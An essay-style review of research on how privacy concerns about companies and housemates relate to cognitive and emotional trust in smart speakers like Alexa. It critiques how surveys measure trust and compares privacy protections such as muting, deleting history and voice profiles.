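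Komiak and Benbasat found that emotional trust influenced customers' willingness to adopt the software beyond the effect of cognitive trust. Cognitive trust also had some influence of its own when the program would only advise customers, but when it would decide for them, cognitive trust mattered only insofar as it made them feel secure. By analogy, our user might let Alexa suggest a pharmacy because its suggestions are usually good, but she would have to feel comfortable with it before letting it order her prescription.

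It is hard to write questions that measure only feelings. Legood and colleagues asked 31 experts to classify McAllister's statements, and 74% of their ratings for the cognitive statements agreed with his label, compared with 43% for the emotional statements. Most experts accepted the sense of loss as emotional, but about two-thirds thought that being able to talk freely about difficulties at work was neither cognitive nor emotional. Legood and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call emotional trust is really a judgement about a relationship. For example, expecting a colleague to listen to your troubles is a belief about that colleague.

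### High on one kind and low on the other

Suppose our user has high cognitive trust in Alexa because it hasn't missed one of her reminders in six months, and she has read Amazon's privacy pages and believes them. If she still feels uneasy every time the light comes on, her emotional trust is low. A widower who lives alone might have high emotional trust but low cognitive trust. He says good night to Alexa and likes hearing the reply, although it often mishears him and he has no idea where his recordings go.

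These two people would probably use their speakers differently. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024) describes experiments that varied how much of each kind of trust participants had in a colleague. High cognitive trust could mostly make up for low emotional trust when participants decided whether to rely on the colleague, but not when they decided whether to share sensitive information. If the same is true of speakers, our user will happily set timers but hesitate to mention sertraline, even after six more months of punctual reminders. This is only a guess, because telling a program something may feel quite different from telling a colleague.

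People like these two may be fairly unusual. Legood and colleagues cite an analysis of research on work teams in which the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76. If scores for voice assistants were as closely related and followed a bell curve, a little over a fifth of people would be above average on one kind and below average on the other. The correlation could be high because people usually feel at ease with those they have reason to trust, or because the two sets of questions measure much the same thing.

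### Trust in what, or in whom?

When our user makes a request, she relies on at least four things, including the assistant, and each can go wrong in different ways. The statements in the last column are examples of how a researcher could measure trust in each one separately.

| What she trusts | What could go wrong | A statement that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's competence | It misses the reminder or gets the drug's name wrong | "Alexa reminds me when I ask it to" |
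| The assistant as a companion | She confides in it and later feels foolish or exposed | "I feel comfortable telling Alexa personal things" |
| The company's handling of data | Amazon uses the request in a way she wouldn't accept | "Amazon treats my information fairly" |
| The people at home | The flatmate opens the history and tells her sister | "My flatmate wouldn't look through my requests" |

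A user could trust Alexa to sound an alarm at nine and trust her flatmate to be discreet, but not trust Amazon at all. Someone else might be terrified of what their partner will find in the Alexa history, even if they trust Amazon completely.

"I trust Alexa" can mean several things. Alexa is the name of the software, but people also use it for the speaker, and some may use it as shorthand for Amazon. If two people both rate their trust in Alexa as 4 out of 5, one may be thinking of how well it handles reminders and the other of how pleasant the voice is, and neither is likely to be considering whether a flatmate could use the speaker to invade their privacy.

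People seem able to answer more precise questions. In *Alexa, she's not human but…*, Pitardi and Marriott (2021) found that users distinguish the assistant from the brand behind it and see the brand as the one collecting their data.

### When trust and privacy questionnaires overlap

*Evaluating Privacy, Security, and Trust Perceptions in Conversational AI* (Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on voice assistants and chatbots, with a main search that ended in June 2023. It found 100 papers on how people perceive privacy and security and 58 on trust. Only three papers turned up in both searches.

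Researchers meant very different things by trust. Some measured trust in the brand, others the assistant's competence, and others the belief that it would not exploit its users. One paper defined trust partly by how little a mobile payment would harm the user's privacy. Another used a privacy questionnaire that included trustworthiness. One study's measure of trust may therefore overlap with another's measure of privacy.

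This overlap can produce a correlation between two attitudes that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a trust questionnaire and a privacy questionnaire have three questions each, and one question is effectively the same in both. Even if the answers to the other questions are unrelated, the two totals will correlate at 0.33, because they share a third of their content. The researcher might conclude that people who feel their privacy is safe trust the assistant more, when the correlation comes from asking them one question twice.

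Questionnaires that mix trust in the company with trust in the assistant can also hide a real connection between privacy concerns and trust. If worry about Amazon lowers people's trust in Amazon but not their trust in Alexa's reminders, a combined score will understate the effect.

Researchers can check for overlap by testing discriminant validity, meaning whether two questionnaires measure different things. Among the papers that used several questions per concept, 63% of those on privacy and security reported such a test, but only 27% of those on trust did. The papers that reported results met the usual standards, so the main problem is missing tests. Passing the test wouldn't show that researchers in two studies mean the same thing by trust. Some researchers used only one question per concept, which rules out most such checks.

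In two studies based on the same model of technology adoption, people with more trust were more likely to intend to use a voice assistant, but a third study based on that model found no significant effect. Leschanowsky and colleagues think the results conflict partly because the studies used inconsistent concepts of trust, though the studies also differed in other ways.

### Does a humanlike voice build trust?

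In 1996 Reeves and Nass proposed that people respond to media technologies as if they were real people. Researchers have found, for example, that people are polite to desktop computers and assign genders to them. A smart speaker offers stronger social cues than a desktop computer, because it has a name and a voice and answers when someone talks to it. These cues can create social presence. If that feels like pleasant company, the user may develop emotional trust, meaning they feel comfortable relying on the assistant.

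Lavado-Nalvaiz and colleagues tested some of these links in *Can the humanisation of smart home speakers improve users’ attitude towards covert information collection?* They surveyed 679 American speaker owners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They called collection "covert" when a company gathers data without asking at the time, so that users may not be aware of it.

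The researchers measured "humanisation", the degree to which owners see their speaker as human-like, by asking them whether it had intentions, a mind of its own, consciousness, free will and emotions. Owners who agreed more strongly also felt more social presence, felt less watched, and had a better opinion of covert data collection. Humanisation correlated with approval of covert collection at about 0.55.

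Trust fell very slightly as humanisation rose from a low level, and then increased more clearly. The researchers had predicted the reverse, that trust would rise at first and then fall once a speaker seemed eerily human. Their 2022 study had come closer to that pattern, with perceived privacy risks falling as humanisation increased from a low level and rising at high levels.

The estimated effect of humanisation on approval of covert collection was also smaller through trust (0.031) than through social presence (0.116). This suggests that owners of a companionable speaker may mind covert collection less even if they aren't convinced that the company is honest.

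The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether humanising a speaker makes people approve of data collection, or whether people who already like the device are more likely to report both. It measured trust in the companies that provide speakers, and three of the four trust questions were about personal information or privacy policies, so it provides little evidence about emotional trust in the assistant. The participants were also unusual, in that about 92% had a degree and more than half were between 25 and 34.

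Some of the statements were odd enough to raise doubts about how carefully people answered. One was that it "makes me feel good" that the speaker collects data without the owner's knowledge. People who agree with everything would inflate the correlations. But careless agreement can't explain the whole pattern, because those people would also have agreed that their speaker was watching them, and owners who humanised their speaker more tended to agree with that less.

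Xu, Chan-Olmsted and Liu (2022), in *Smart Speakers Require Smart Management*, surveyed 991 people who owned or had used a smart speaker. Those who felt more social presence were not significantly more or less concerned about privacy, but they took more precautions, such as reviewing their settings, deleting their history and not linking their friends' contact details.

These differences were small. On a seven-point scale of how much people reviewed their settings, scores were 0.18 points higher for each extra point of social presence (also on a seven-point scale) and 0.34 points higher for each extra point of privacy concern (on a five-point scale). Xu and colleagues suggest that people apply the rules of human relationships to the speaker, including keeping some things to themselves.

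The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. Lavado-Nalvaiz and colleagues asked what owners thought of data collection, while Xu and colleagues asked what people did about their settings and did not measure trust. Someone could like Alexa, not mind Amazon collecting data, and still keep her friends' phone numbers out of the app.

Experiments can show better than surveys whether humanlike design causes a change. Leschanowsky and colleagues describe an experiment by Ischen and colleagues (2020) in which people had fewer privacy concerns with a humanlike chatbot than with a machine-like one and disclosed more to it. But the humanlike chatbot had no such advantage over an ordinary website. Its design may have made up for the awkwardness of dealing with a chatbot without making people more open than they would have been anyway.

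The most direct evidence about emotional trust also doesn't support the theory. Pal, Babakerkhell and Roy (2022), in *How Perceptions of Trust and Intrusiveness Affect the Adoption of Voice Activated Personal Assistants*, measured cognitive and emotional trust separately, with questions adapted from Komiak and Benbasat. They found that seeing the assistant as more humanlike had no significant effect on emotional trust, although they had expected it to increase that trust. Cho's experiment with health questions likewise found that speaking increased social presence only when the topic wasn't very sensitive. A humanlike voice probably makes a speaker feel more like company, but the evidence that it increases emotional trust is much weaker, particularly for a subject like antidepressants.

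### Children and newer assistants

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that children trusted voice assistants to answer simple factual questions but turned to people for personal ones, with differences by age.

Despite that general pattern, some children may tell a speaker things they would keep from their friends. A child who does this may trust the assistant as a companion without realising who else can access what she says. If she tells Alexa who she has a crush on, her father may be able to play the recording the next day, whereas a friend might have kept the secret.

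Most of these studies examined assistants that followed short commands. Leschanowsky and colleagues found only one study of ChatGPT, and all the surveys of speaker owners described here predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. In a more recent review of trust in AI voice assistants, Zantis and Leonidou propose that humanlike design affects cognitive, emotional and behavioural trust, but they drew this framework from earlier literature and did not test it.

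Newer assistants can hold longer conversations and remember what people tell them, which could strengthen both kinds of trust. Our user may find Alexa+ more capable than the old Alexa and more pleasant to talk to. But the failures in the *VoxPrivacy* tests suggest that it would not necessarily be better at keeping her secrets.

### Is this trust misplaced?

The main argument against trusting a speaker because it feels friendly is that owners can't tell from its voice what the company does. When Amazon withdrew on-device processing in March 2025, Alexa sounded the same, even though some owners had lost a good reason to trust their Echo.

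Feelings can also outlast the reasons for them. McAllister noted that once people decide a colleague cares about them, they tend to explain away evidence to the contrary. If the widower reads that people at Amazon review some recordings, he may decide that this has nothing to do with the Alexa who wishes him good night.

Companies could take advantage of this. Lavado-Nalvaiz and colleagues advise designers to increase social presence because it makes users feel less watched and improves their attitude to covert data collection, although they also call for ethical limits. If users feel less watched while the company collects as much data as before, their feelings reflect their situation less accurately.

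But feeling at ease with a speaker can be a reasonable response to experience. People can't reread a privacy policy before every request. If Alexa has given our user 180 reminders on time, her comfort in relying on it reflects a good deal of evidence. In Komiak and Benbasat's study, customers' reasons for trusting the software influenced their decisions largely by making them feel secure, which fits this view. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that people who experience a speaker as a social being don't necessarily become less cautious.

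Both arguments can be right because they concern trust in different things. Those 180 reminders are excellent evidence that Alexa will go off at nine, but almost no evidence about how Amazon handles the transcripts, and none about whether the flatmate reads them. It would be a mistake to treat comfort with the assistant as knowledge about the company or the household.

It is unclear how often people make that mistake. Pitardi and Marriott found that users tell the assistant and the brand apart, which suggests that many people don't make it, but the link between humanising a speaker and trusting its provider suggests that some do. An experiment could help settle this by giving people the same assistant with either a warm or a flat voice and asking separately how much they trust the assistant, the company and the people they live with.

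## How does each kind of concern affect each kind of trust?

Smart speaker owners tend to worry more about companies than about the people they live with, but their concerns about the people they live with may matter more for trust. Pal and colleagues surveyed 466 voice assistant users in India, measuring four privacy concerns and testing whether each was linked to cognitive and emotional trust. The table shows which links were statistically significant.

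| Concern about | Cognitive trust | Emotional trust |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | Yes | Yes |
| The household | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor and third parties | No | Yes |
| The government | No | No |

Pal and colleagues class the first two concerns as social and the last two as institutional. Most other researchers have used a single measure of concern, a single measure of trust, or both, so conclusions about how each kind of concern affects each kind of trust depend on this survey and a good deal of indirect evidence.

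### How far to rely on the Indian survey

The Indian result is compatible with the British survey by Lutz and Newlands, whose averages show only how worried people were. A link with trust shows whether people who worry more trust the assistant differently, presumably less. If almost everyone is moderately uneasy about vendors, that unease can't explain why some people trust Alexa and others don't. Worry about the household could explain it, even if only a minority feel it.

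The contrast between social and institutional concerns depends partly on how we class worry about the assistant itself. Someone who dislikes Alexa listening may be worried about Amazon. If we moved the assistant row to the institutional side, each side would contain a concern linked to both kinds of trust, and the contrast would depend on the household row alone. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a study of AI companions, also notes that the boundary between the two dimensions of privacy often blurs when people talk to an AI.

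A "yes" next to a "no" also doesn't prove that one link is stronger than the other. In an invented example, household concern has a coefficient of −0.12 and vendor concern has a coefficient of −0.08, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between the two coefficients is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance.

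The result may also depend on household size. Pal and colleagues found that users who saw the assistant as intrusive used it less, and that the effect was stronger in large households. More people can overhear a speaker in a large household, so household concern may be less strongly related to trust for couples or people who live alone.

### Four hypotheses

Each of the two kinds of concern could affect each of the two kinds of trust, which makes four possible paths. All four are hypotheses, including those for which the Indian survey offers some support.

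Worry about institutions could lower cognitive trust because honesty and goodwill are part of that trust. If our user learns that an Amazon reviewer may hear her ask for a sertraline reminder, she has reason to think the company is less open than she assumed. She has less reason to doubt the assistant, because her reminders still go off at nine. If people separate the company from the assistant, as Pitardi and Marriott found, that would explain why vendor concern had no significant link with cognitive trust in India. Worry about institutions therefore seems more likely to lower cognitive trust in the company than in the assistant.

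Institutional concern could also make people uncomfortable without changing how well they think the assistant works. Our user may think Alexa is excellent at reminders and still tense up when the light comes on. Park, Choi and Jung (2020), in *Users' Cognitive and Affective Response to the Risk to Privacy*, found that anger, anxiety and disappointment helped explain the link between smart speaker users' privacy concerns and their privacy behaviour. It is hard to feel comfortable relying on something that makes you anxious, though these feelings aren't the same as low emotional trust.

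The argument against this second path is that data misuse is remote and usually invisible, so people who worry about it when a researcher asks may not think about it when they use the speaker. The Indian survey supports the path for vendors but not for governments. People may not blame a speaker for what a government does, or they may assume that the government could get the same information from their phone.

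Social concern seems most likely to affect emotional trust, because exposure in front of other people is immediately embarrassing. If our user dreads the nine o'clock announcement, she is not comfortable relying on the speaker. But she may blame her flatmate for being nosy rather than blame Alexa. The effect could also go the other way. Someone who fears other people's judgement may find it easier to ask a machine about antidepressants than to ask a friend, so more social concern would go with more emotional trust. This would probably require that the speaker is in a private room and that nobody else can open its history.

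Pal and colleagues also found a link between social concern and cognitive trust, though this path seems the least obvious. The link may exist because people expect a competent assistant to be discreet. A speaker that names a drug in front of a room full of guests has done its job badly, even if the reminder was on time. The Canadians in Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov's study who worried about voice mix-ups were similarly doubting their speakers' competence. But the fear that a flatmate will open her own Alexa history shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of how well Alexa works.

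A privacy concern that damages cognitive trust could also damage emotional trust as a result. In Komiak and Benbasat's account, reasons to trust software affect people's decisions largely by making them feel secure. If so, a regression that predicts emotional trust from both the concern and cognitive trust will show only the concern's direct effect. To get the full effect, researchers have to add the indirect effect through cognitive trust.

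### Why studies with a single measure of concern disagree

*Healthcare Voice AI Assistants* (2024) calls earlier research on general-purpose assistants inconclusive, because some studies suggest that privacy risks influence trust and others suggest they don't. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

In one survey, privacy worries appeared to have a large effect on trust when measured with one set of questions and no effect when measured with another. Pal, Roy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 675 people in India and Thailand in early 2021 for *The effect of trust and its antecedents towards determining users’ behavioral intention*. Most were between 26 and 33, and all had used a voice device for at least six months. The statements measuring "perceived privacy risk" included a fear that personal data "may be misused", and those measuring "perceived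 privacy concern" included a concern that submitted information "may be misused". They report a coefficient of −0.565 from risk to trust and −0.003 from concern to trust.

The researchers conclude that privacy concerns do not affect trust, and suggest that people care less about privacy when a technology is very useful to them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same people's fear of misuse had one of the largest coefficients in the model. A simpler explanation is that privacy concerns and fear of misuse, which correlated at 0.53, overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects reliably.

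The published correlations allow a rough check. Trust correlated at −0.21 with risk and −0.13 with concern. With only these two predictors, the coefficient for concern is:

(−0.133 − (−0.212 × 0.527)) ÷ (1 − 0.527²) ≈ −0.03

Concern has a weak negative correlation with trust, and almost all of it disappears once the regression includes risk. Concern may still be relevant, because the regression attributes the overlap between concern and risk to risk.

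The same calculation gives about −0.20 for risk, far smaller than the published −0.565. The other predictors in the full model can't explain the gap, because the published coefficients and correlations contradict each other elsewhere too. Trust is the model's only predictor of people's intention to use the devices, so its standardised coefficient should equal the correlation between the two, but the coefficient is 0.032 and the correlation is 0.61. At least one of the tables must contain errors, and the safest reading is that both privacy measures were fairly weakly related to trust.

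Studies also differ in what kind of trust they measure. Pitardi and Marriott surveyed 466 people in the UK. Their trust questions covered whether the assistant makes truthful claims and whether users believe what it tells them. Their privacy questions covered stolen details, confidentiality, financial transactions and excessive data collection. There is no strong reason to expect the two sets of answers to match.

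Pitardi and Marriott predicted that privacy concern would lower trust, but described the relationship they found as "peculiar". Trust came from social presence and from seeing the assistant as intelligent and competent. The two-country survey by Pal and colleagues used similar trust questions, including whether people believe what the device tells them. This may be another reason its privacy correlations were so low.

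In a survey of 1,160 users and non-users of voice assistants, Liao, Vitak and colleagues (2019) instead measured trust in companies to honour a social contract with their customers, meaning shared expectations about how a company should behave. Privacy concern and trust are then both about the company, so a connection between them is easier to interpret. That connection still doesn't show whether people feel at ease with the assistant's voice or trust their flatmate.

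The wording of the questions can reverse the sign of a result. EL Mezzi, Rydz and Cha (2020), in *A Study on Gender Difference in Antecedents of Trust and Continuance Intention*, asked 157 people from six world regions about cognitive and emotional trust. They predicted that privacy concern would lower both, but their "privacy concern" questions asked about protection, for example whether the speaker has enough security features. The coefficients were positive, at around 0.2, yet the researchers counted their predictions as confirmed. The sensible interpretation is that people who felt protected trusted the speaker more, not that worried people did, as the label implies.

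The questions also overlapped. Cognitive trust included whether the speaker provides "safe services", and emotional trust included feeling "secure" using it. Both are close to having enough security features. The privacy score correlated at 0.65 with cognitive trust and 0.64 with emotional trust, so there is no sign that privacy mattered more for one than the other.

EL Mezzi and colleagues conclude that privacy influences women's trust more than men's. Their more detailed results are less clear-cut, with a link between privacy and cognitive trust for women and one between privacy and emotional trust for men. With only 80 women and 74 men, a coefficient of about 0.2 is close to the smallest the study could detect, so chance could easily determine which links were significant in which group.

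Other researchers have measured privacy together with other qualities, so its effect on trust can't be isolated. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *What Influences the Perceived Trust of a Voice-Enabled Smart Home System*, surveyed 475 Chinese users and had no separate variable for privacy concern. They treated privacy protection as one aspect of "system quality", along with recognising commands accurately and responding quickly. Users who rated system quality higher also trusted the system more, but that could be because they felt their data was safe or because the speaker understood them.

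A more recent survey of 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 has the same problem (Campbell and Shrestha, 2026). It used a single measure of perceived privacy risk and combined trust with the transparency of the assistant's algorithms. A teenager worried that her mother will see her questions could get the same risk score as one worried that Google will keep them.

### What a combined score can hide

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single concern score can conceal. Suppose researchers measure everything on a scale from 1 to 5, and these two equations describe how concern is related to trust:

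- Cognitive trust = 5.0 − 0.4 × institutional concern − 0.1 × social concern
- Emotional trust = 3.5 − 0.3 × institutional concern + 0.3 × social concern

The second equation has a plus sign because people who fear others' judgement may find a machine easier to talk to. Our user worries mainly about her flatmate, who holds the account and worries mainly about Amazon.

| | Our user | Her flatmate |
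|---|---|---|
| Institutional concern | 2 | 4 |
| Social concern | 4 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 3 | 3 |
| Cognitive trust | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Emotional trust | 4.1 | 2.9 |

A researcher who kept only the average would see two equally concerned people and couldn't explain why one trusts Alexa so much more than the other. If the two concerns vary equally across the whole sample, the equations for the combined score become:

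- Cognitive trust = 5.0 − 0.5 × combined concern
- Emotional trust = 3.5 + 0 × combined concern

Privacy concern lowers cognitive trust, and institutional concern accounts for four-fifths of that effect. Both kinds of concern also affect emotional trust, but in opposite directions, so their effects cancel out. A researcher who did not separate the two kinds would miss how much institutional concern contributes to the drop in cognitive trust, and would report no effect on emotional trust, which is badly misleading.

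Measuring the concerns separately doesn't solve everything, because people's answers about their household may barely vary. Suppose now that each extra point of either concern lowers trust by 0.3 points, so that the two matter equally. A hundred people give these answers, again invented:

| Concern score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People giving it for institutions | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
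| People giving it for their household | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The spread (standard deviation) is 1.10 for institutions and 0.54 for the household. If everything else that affects trust has a standard deviation of 0.9, the size of each correlation is:

(0.3 × spread of concern) ÷ √((0.3 × spread of concern)² + 0.9²)

That gives correlations with trust of −0.34 for institutional concern and −0.18 for household concern. In a sample of 100, a correlation must be at least about 0.20 in size to be statistically significant. The researchers would probably report that only institutional concern matters, even though each point of household concern lowers trust by just as much. Nearly all the information about household concern's effect comes from the few people who score high on it, and a small survey includes hardly any of them.

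Real answers may be less bunched than this. In the British survey, Echo users' answers about household members were spread almost twice as widely, so the correlation would shrink much less. Bunching also can't explain the household result in India, because it makes a real link harder to find.

### Does worry reduce trust, or does trust reduce worry?

Researchers who test these paths with surveys assume that the effect runs from concern to trust. In a one-off survey with two standardised measures and nothing else in the model, the coefficient would be the same in either direction, for example −0.3.

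Trust could plausibly affect concern, rather than the other way round. A user who already thinks Amazon is decent may assume that the people who review its recordings are careful, and not worry about them. In *The Robot Privacy Paradox*, a survey about social robots, Lutz and Tamó-Larrieux tested trust as one of the possible sources of privacy concern. They also measured concern about the manufacturer separately from social concern, and found that people were more concerned about the manufacturer.

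Concern and trust could also both result from what people think of the brand. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2022), a study of how explanations affect opinions of voice assistants, found that the company providing the assistant had the greatest effect on trust. It raises the question of whether people choose Siri because they already care about privacy, or start to care because Apple markets Siri as private. If liking a brand correlated at 0.6 with trust and −0.6 with concern, these links alone would produce a correlation of −0.36 between concern and trust, even if neither affected the other.

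A user's opinion of the brand explains institutional concern better than social concern, because what she thinks of Amazon has little to do with whether her flatmate gossips. A general tendency to be suspicious could still make her distrust both her flatmate and Alexa. A bad experience, such as hearing the speaker read out a private message in front of guests, could also make her worry about other people and doubt the assistant.

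Who takes part in a study also affects the results, because surveys of owners leave out the distrustful non-users described in *Alexa, Are You Listening?* Owners who worried a lot but bought a speaker anyway may have done so because they had unusually high trust in the maker. This can weaken the negative relationship between concern and trust among owners, or even reverse it. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem by including non-users, but they then have to account for how living with a speaker may change people's feelings about it.

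Privacy cynicism, roughly the feeling that it is pointless to try to protect one's data, may affect trust differently from concern. Acikgoz and Perez Vega found that more cynical people had a worse attitude towards using voice assistants but trusted them more. Some people who have given up on privacy may stop treating it as a reason for distrust, or talk themselves into trusting something they use every day.

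Trust may also change what people do about a worry without changing the worry itself. Saffarizadeh, Boodraj and Alashoor (2017) asked whether a conversational assistant that discloses things about itself changes how much privacy concern holds users back from disclosing things in return, and whether cognitive and emotional trust explain any change. *The Stranger in My Pocket* (Özer Çizer, Köse and Bulut, 2025) describes trust in the brand as weakening the effect of privacy concern on whether people accept an assistant. If so, our user could be as worried about Amazon as she was last year and still mention sertraline because she has come to feel comfortable with Alexa. Concern and trust could then be unrelated in a survey even though both affect what she says.

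An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could lend the same model of speaker to people in shared homes and randomly divide them into four groups. The first group would learn that company reviewers may hear recordings, the second that the account holder can play them, the third both facts, and the fourth neither. The researchers would measure cognitive and emotional trust, with separate questions about the assistant and the company. Brand attitudes would be similar across the groups on average, so they couldn't explain a difference in trust between groups.

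This would show how learning about a threat changes trust, but not that worry was the reason, because someone might decide that Amazon is dishonest without being worried for herself. The researchers would also have to screen participants carefully, because telling people that an account holder can listen to their recordings could put someone with a controlling partner at risk. A second experiment could test whether trust affects worry by giving some people a speaker that often makes mistakes, or by putting different brand names on the same device, and then measuring how much participants worry.

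Researchers could also question the same people every few months to see whether concern rises before or after trust falls. Comparing each person with their own usual answers rules out the effect of stable differences between people, such as a lifelong dislike of Amazon. People who move home would be especially useful to study, since a new flatmate changes the social threat while the speaker and the company stay the same. If our user's comfort with Alexa fell after such a move but her opinion of Amazon didn't, that would be fairly good evidence that social concern affects emotional trust.

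Sudden changes by a company could do the same for institutional concern. Amazon's withdrawal of on-device processing in March 2025 didn't change what people at home could hear and see. A researcher who had questioned owners in February and again in April could have checked which kind of trust fell. But so few customers used the setting that the study would mostly have measured reactions to the news.

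## Which protections answer which threat, and do they restore trust?

Our user needs one protection to keep her sertraline reminder from her flatmate and another to keep it from Amazon. If the reminder goes to her phone, for example, nobody in the kitchen hears it, but Amazon still gets the request.

| Protection | Threat it reduces | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mute button | The speaker picking up speech by mistake | Reminders still play aloud, and old recordings remain |
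| Unplugging | The same, with less need to trust the maker | The speaker can't do anything, including give reminders |
| Deleting history | Later access by the company, police, hackers or the account holder | The company has already processed the request |
| Opting out of human review | Staff and contractors hearing requests | Automated processing and all threats at home |
| On-device processing | Collection by the company | Overhearing, and any history on the speaker itself |
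| Voice profiles | Housemates asking for someone else's messages | The company may hold a voiceprint |
| Separate accounts | The account holder reading other people's requests | The company can link requests to a named person |
| Guest mode | Guests' requests entering the host's history | Somebody has to switch it on, and the company still processes requests |
| Delivery to a phone | Other people overhearing the answer | The company still handles the message, and others may see the screen |

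### Stopping the microphone

Anyone in the room can press a smart speaker's mute button, even without access to the account. This turns off the microphones, so the speaker can't mistake "a lesson" for "Alexa" and upload part of a conversation. But the button doesn't turn off the sound, so a muted Echo can still announce a nine o'clock reminder to take sertraline.

Many people don't believe that muting works. The Echo has an internal switch that disables its microphones, as Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) note in *Powering for Privacy*, but owners can't see it and have to trust that it works. Some unplug the speaker instead, but *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) notes that they then have to plug it back in and wait for it to restart. Our user would also miss her reminder if the speaker was unplugged at nine.

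*PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) presents two prototypes meant to make this easier. One cuts the speaker's power, and the other jams its microphones with noise. Jamming is less reliable because some microphones may still pick up speech.

In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia protect their privacy. Sixteen users, 13 of them men, drew maps of their homes, kept privacy diaries and said what they would do in situations such as a guest getting into their contacts. The researchers then interviewed them. Participants muted or unplugged their speakers, set passwords and avoided sensitive topics. About half checked their logs or adjusted settings, while the others didn't know about the settings or found them frustrating. One woman unplugged her speaker because she "didn't trust the mute button."

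Several participants protected themselves by choosing where to put the speaker. One man kept his in his bedroom and hadn't told his family about it, and another chose the bedroom to make the speaker hard for visitors to use. This helps against guests and relatives, but it puts the company's microphone in one of the most private rooms in the house. The interviews were in English, which may have limited what some participants could express, and 16 people are too few to show how common these habits are.

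It is also unclear how far the habits are specific to Saudi Arabia. *Cultural Dimensions of Privacy Behaviours in Smart Speakers*, by Alorini, Abahussein and colleagues, compares precautions in four Western countries, but its Dutch and Canadian figures each come from a single study with about 25 participants. It also gives the number of British participants as 216, although the five British studies it describes had 516 in total.

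The most complete protection is to say nothing private near the speaker. If our user never mentions sertraline there, neither her flatmate nor Amazon can learn about it that way. Brause and Blank (2023), in *'There are some things that I would never ask Alexa'*, link what they call "privacy work" to contextual integrity. This kind of privacy work is reliable, but people have to keep doing it, and each thing they won't ask makes the speaker less useful.

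### After the request has left the room

Deleting the sertraline request stops the flatmate from playing it later and reduces what a hacker or the police could get from Amazon. But the history is in the flatmate's app, so our user might have to ask the flatmate to delete it, which would point out the request our user wants to hide. If a controlling partner holds the account, a gap in the history could make him suspicious.

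Deletion may also not remove what the company has already inferred about the user. *Echoes of Privacy* reports 1,171 experiments over 20 months on how the three most popular voice assistants profile their users. The profiles were sometimes wrong, and the assistants could profile users without any interaction.

Opting out of human review addresses only the worry that scored highest in the British survey, that contractors listen to private conversations. The company's computers still process the request. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, Alexa's option to refuse to "help improve" the service seems to have disappeared in 2025.

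On-device processing would do the most against institutional threats, because a company can't review, sell or leak audio that it never receives. It also fits how people perceive the risk, since the Chinese participants surveyed by Zhang and colleagues saw more danger once data was sent over the internet. But Amazon has withdrawn its version, and on-device processing would not stop someone in the home, such as a flatmate, from snooping.

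### Two conflicts in a shared home

A voice profile could stop Alexa from reading out our user's reminders when her flatmate asks for them. To tell their voices apart, Alexa needs a voiceprint, which is a stored description of our user's voice. Our user would gain some privacy from her flatmate, but she would be giving Amazon a voiceprint that, unlike a password, she can't change if it leaks. A voice can also contain clues to a person's health.

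That exchange makes sense if the flatmate is nosy and the user doesn't much mind what Amazon knows, but very little sense if the flatmate is discreet. A voice profile protects answers to questions, but it can't detect who is in the kitchen when the speaker makes an announcement at nine o'clock. Announcements need another protection, such as delivery to her phone or the discretion mode that Warin and colleagues proposed.

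The history page creates a different conflict, because it helps people check what the company records but also lets the account holder read everyone else's requests. An owner who finds a recording of an argument in which nobody said "Alexa" has evidence that the speaker activated by mistake. Without the page, she would have to rely on what the company says it collects. Hiding the page from the flatmate would protect our user from her, but then nobody in the flat could check what Amazon had recorded.

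Giving each person a private history could help with this, but it usually requires collecting everyone's voiceprint so the speaker can identify who is talking. Our user could avoid that by buying her own Echo and opening her own account. Her requests are now mixed in with her flatmate's under the flatmate's name, but if she had her own account, Amazon could link her sertraline request to her name, address and purchases.

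Hernández Acosta (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control in Voice-Controlled Digital Assistants*, built a prototype that avoids part of this problem. It recognises voices on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer with limited processing power, like a smart speaker, so the company doesn't need the voiceprint. Each person gets a local profile and can see only their own interactions. In tests, the system distinguished legitimate users from others with 99% accuracy. But it still relied on Amazon's voice service, so it protected people from each other much better than from the company. It is also unclear whose history should hold an accidental recording of two people talking.

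Commercial speakers don't offer anything this precise. Carreira, Berger and colleagues, who surveyed 90 people for *Who's Listening?*, point out that the privacy controls are usually too coarse to suit everyone who shares a device.

### What German owners use and want

Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt (2024), in *Alexa, How Do You Protect My Privacy?*, surveyed 1,103 German speaker owners in August 2022, using quotas for age, gender and education to make the sample representative. About half had used at least one privacy setting. The most popular were reviewing voice recordings (32% of owners), reviewing smart home activity (31%) and deleting recordings (29%). The main reasons for not using the settings were not knowing they existed (32%) and not caring about them (20%). Fewer people said the settings were too complicated (9%) or took too much time (7%).

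The same owners said all the settings were important. They rated muting highest, followed by control over what skills can access and the ability to review and delete smart home activity. Calling a setting important takes no effort, so these ratings are weaker evidence of demand than actual use is.

Owners also wanted speakers to process and store recordings locally. Among possible new features, they most wanted one that would tell them what a recording could reveal about them, followed by a private mode that stores nothing and a way to mute the speaker by voice. However, a speaker that is really muted can't hear a command to unmute.

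Most of these wishes concern the company. Owners were more inclined to delete accidental recordings and requests about money than recordings of guests or children. The survey included only owners, and guests might well have ranked their own recordings higher. Only 46% agreed that other people in the household could review past interactions, so many owners may not have known about this threat.

Men valued being able to review past interactions more than women did, and women valued muting more. The researchers don't explain the difference. Perhaps women are less likely to manage the speaker's account, which isn't needed for muting.

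### Can a visible control restore trust?

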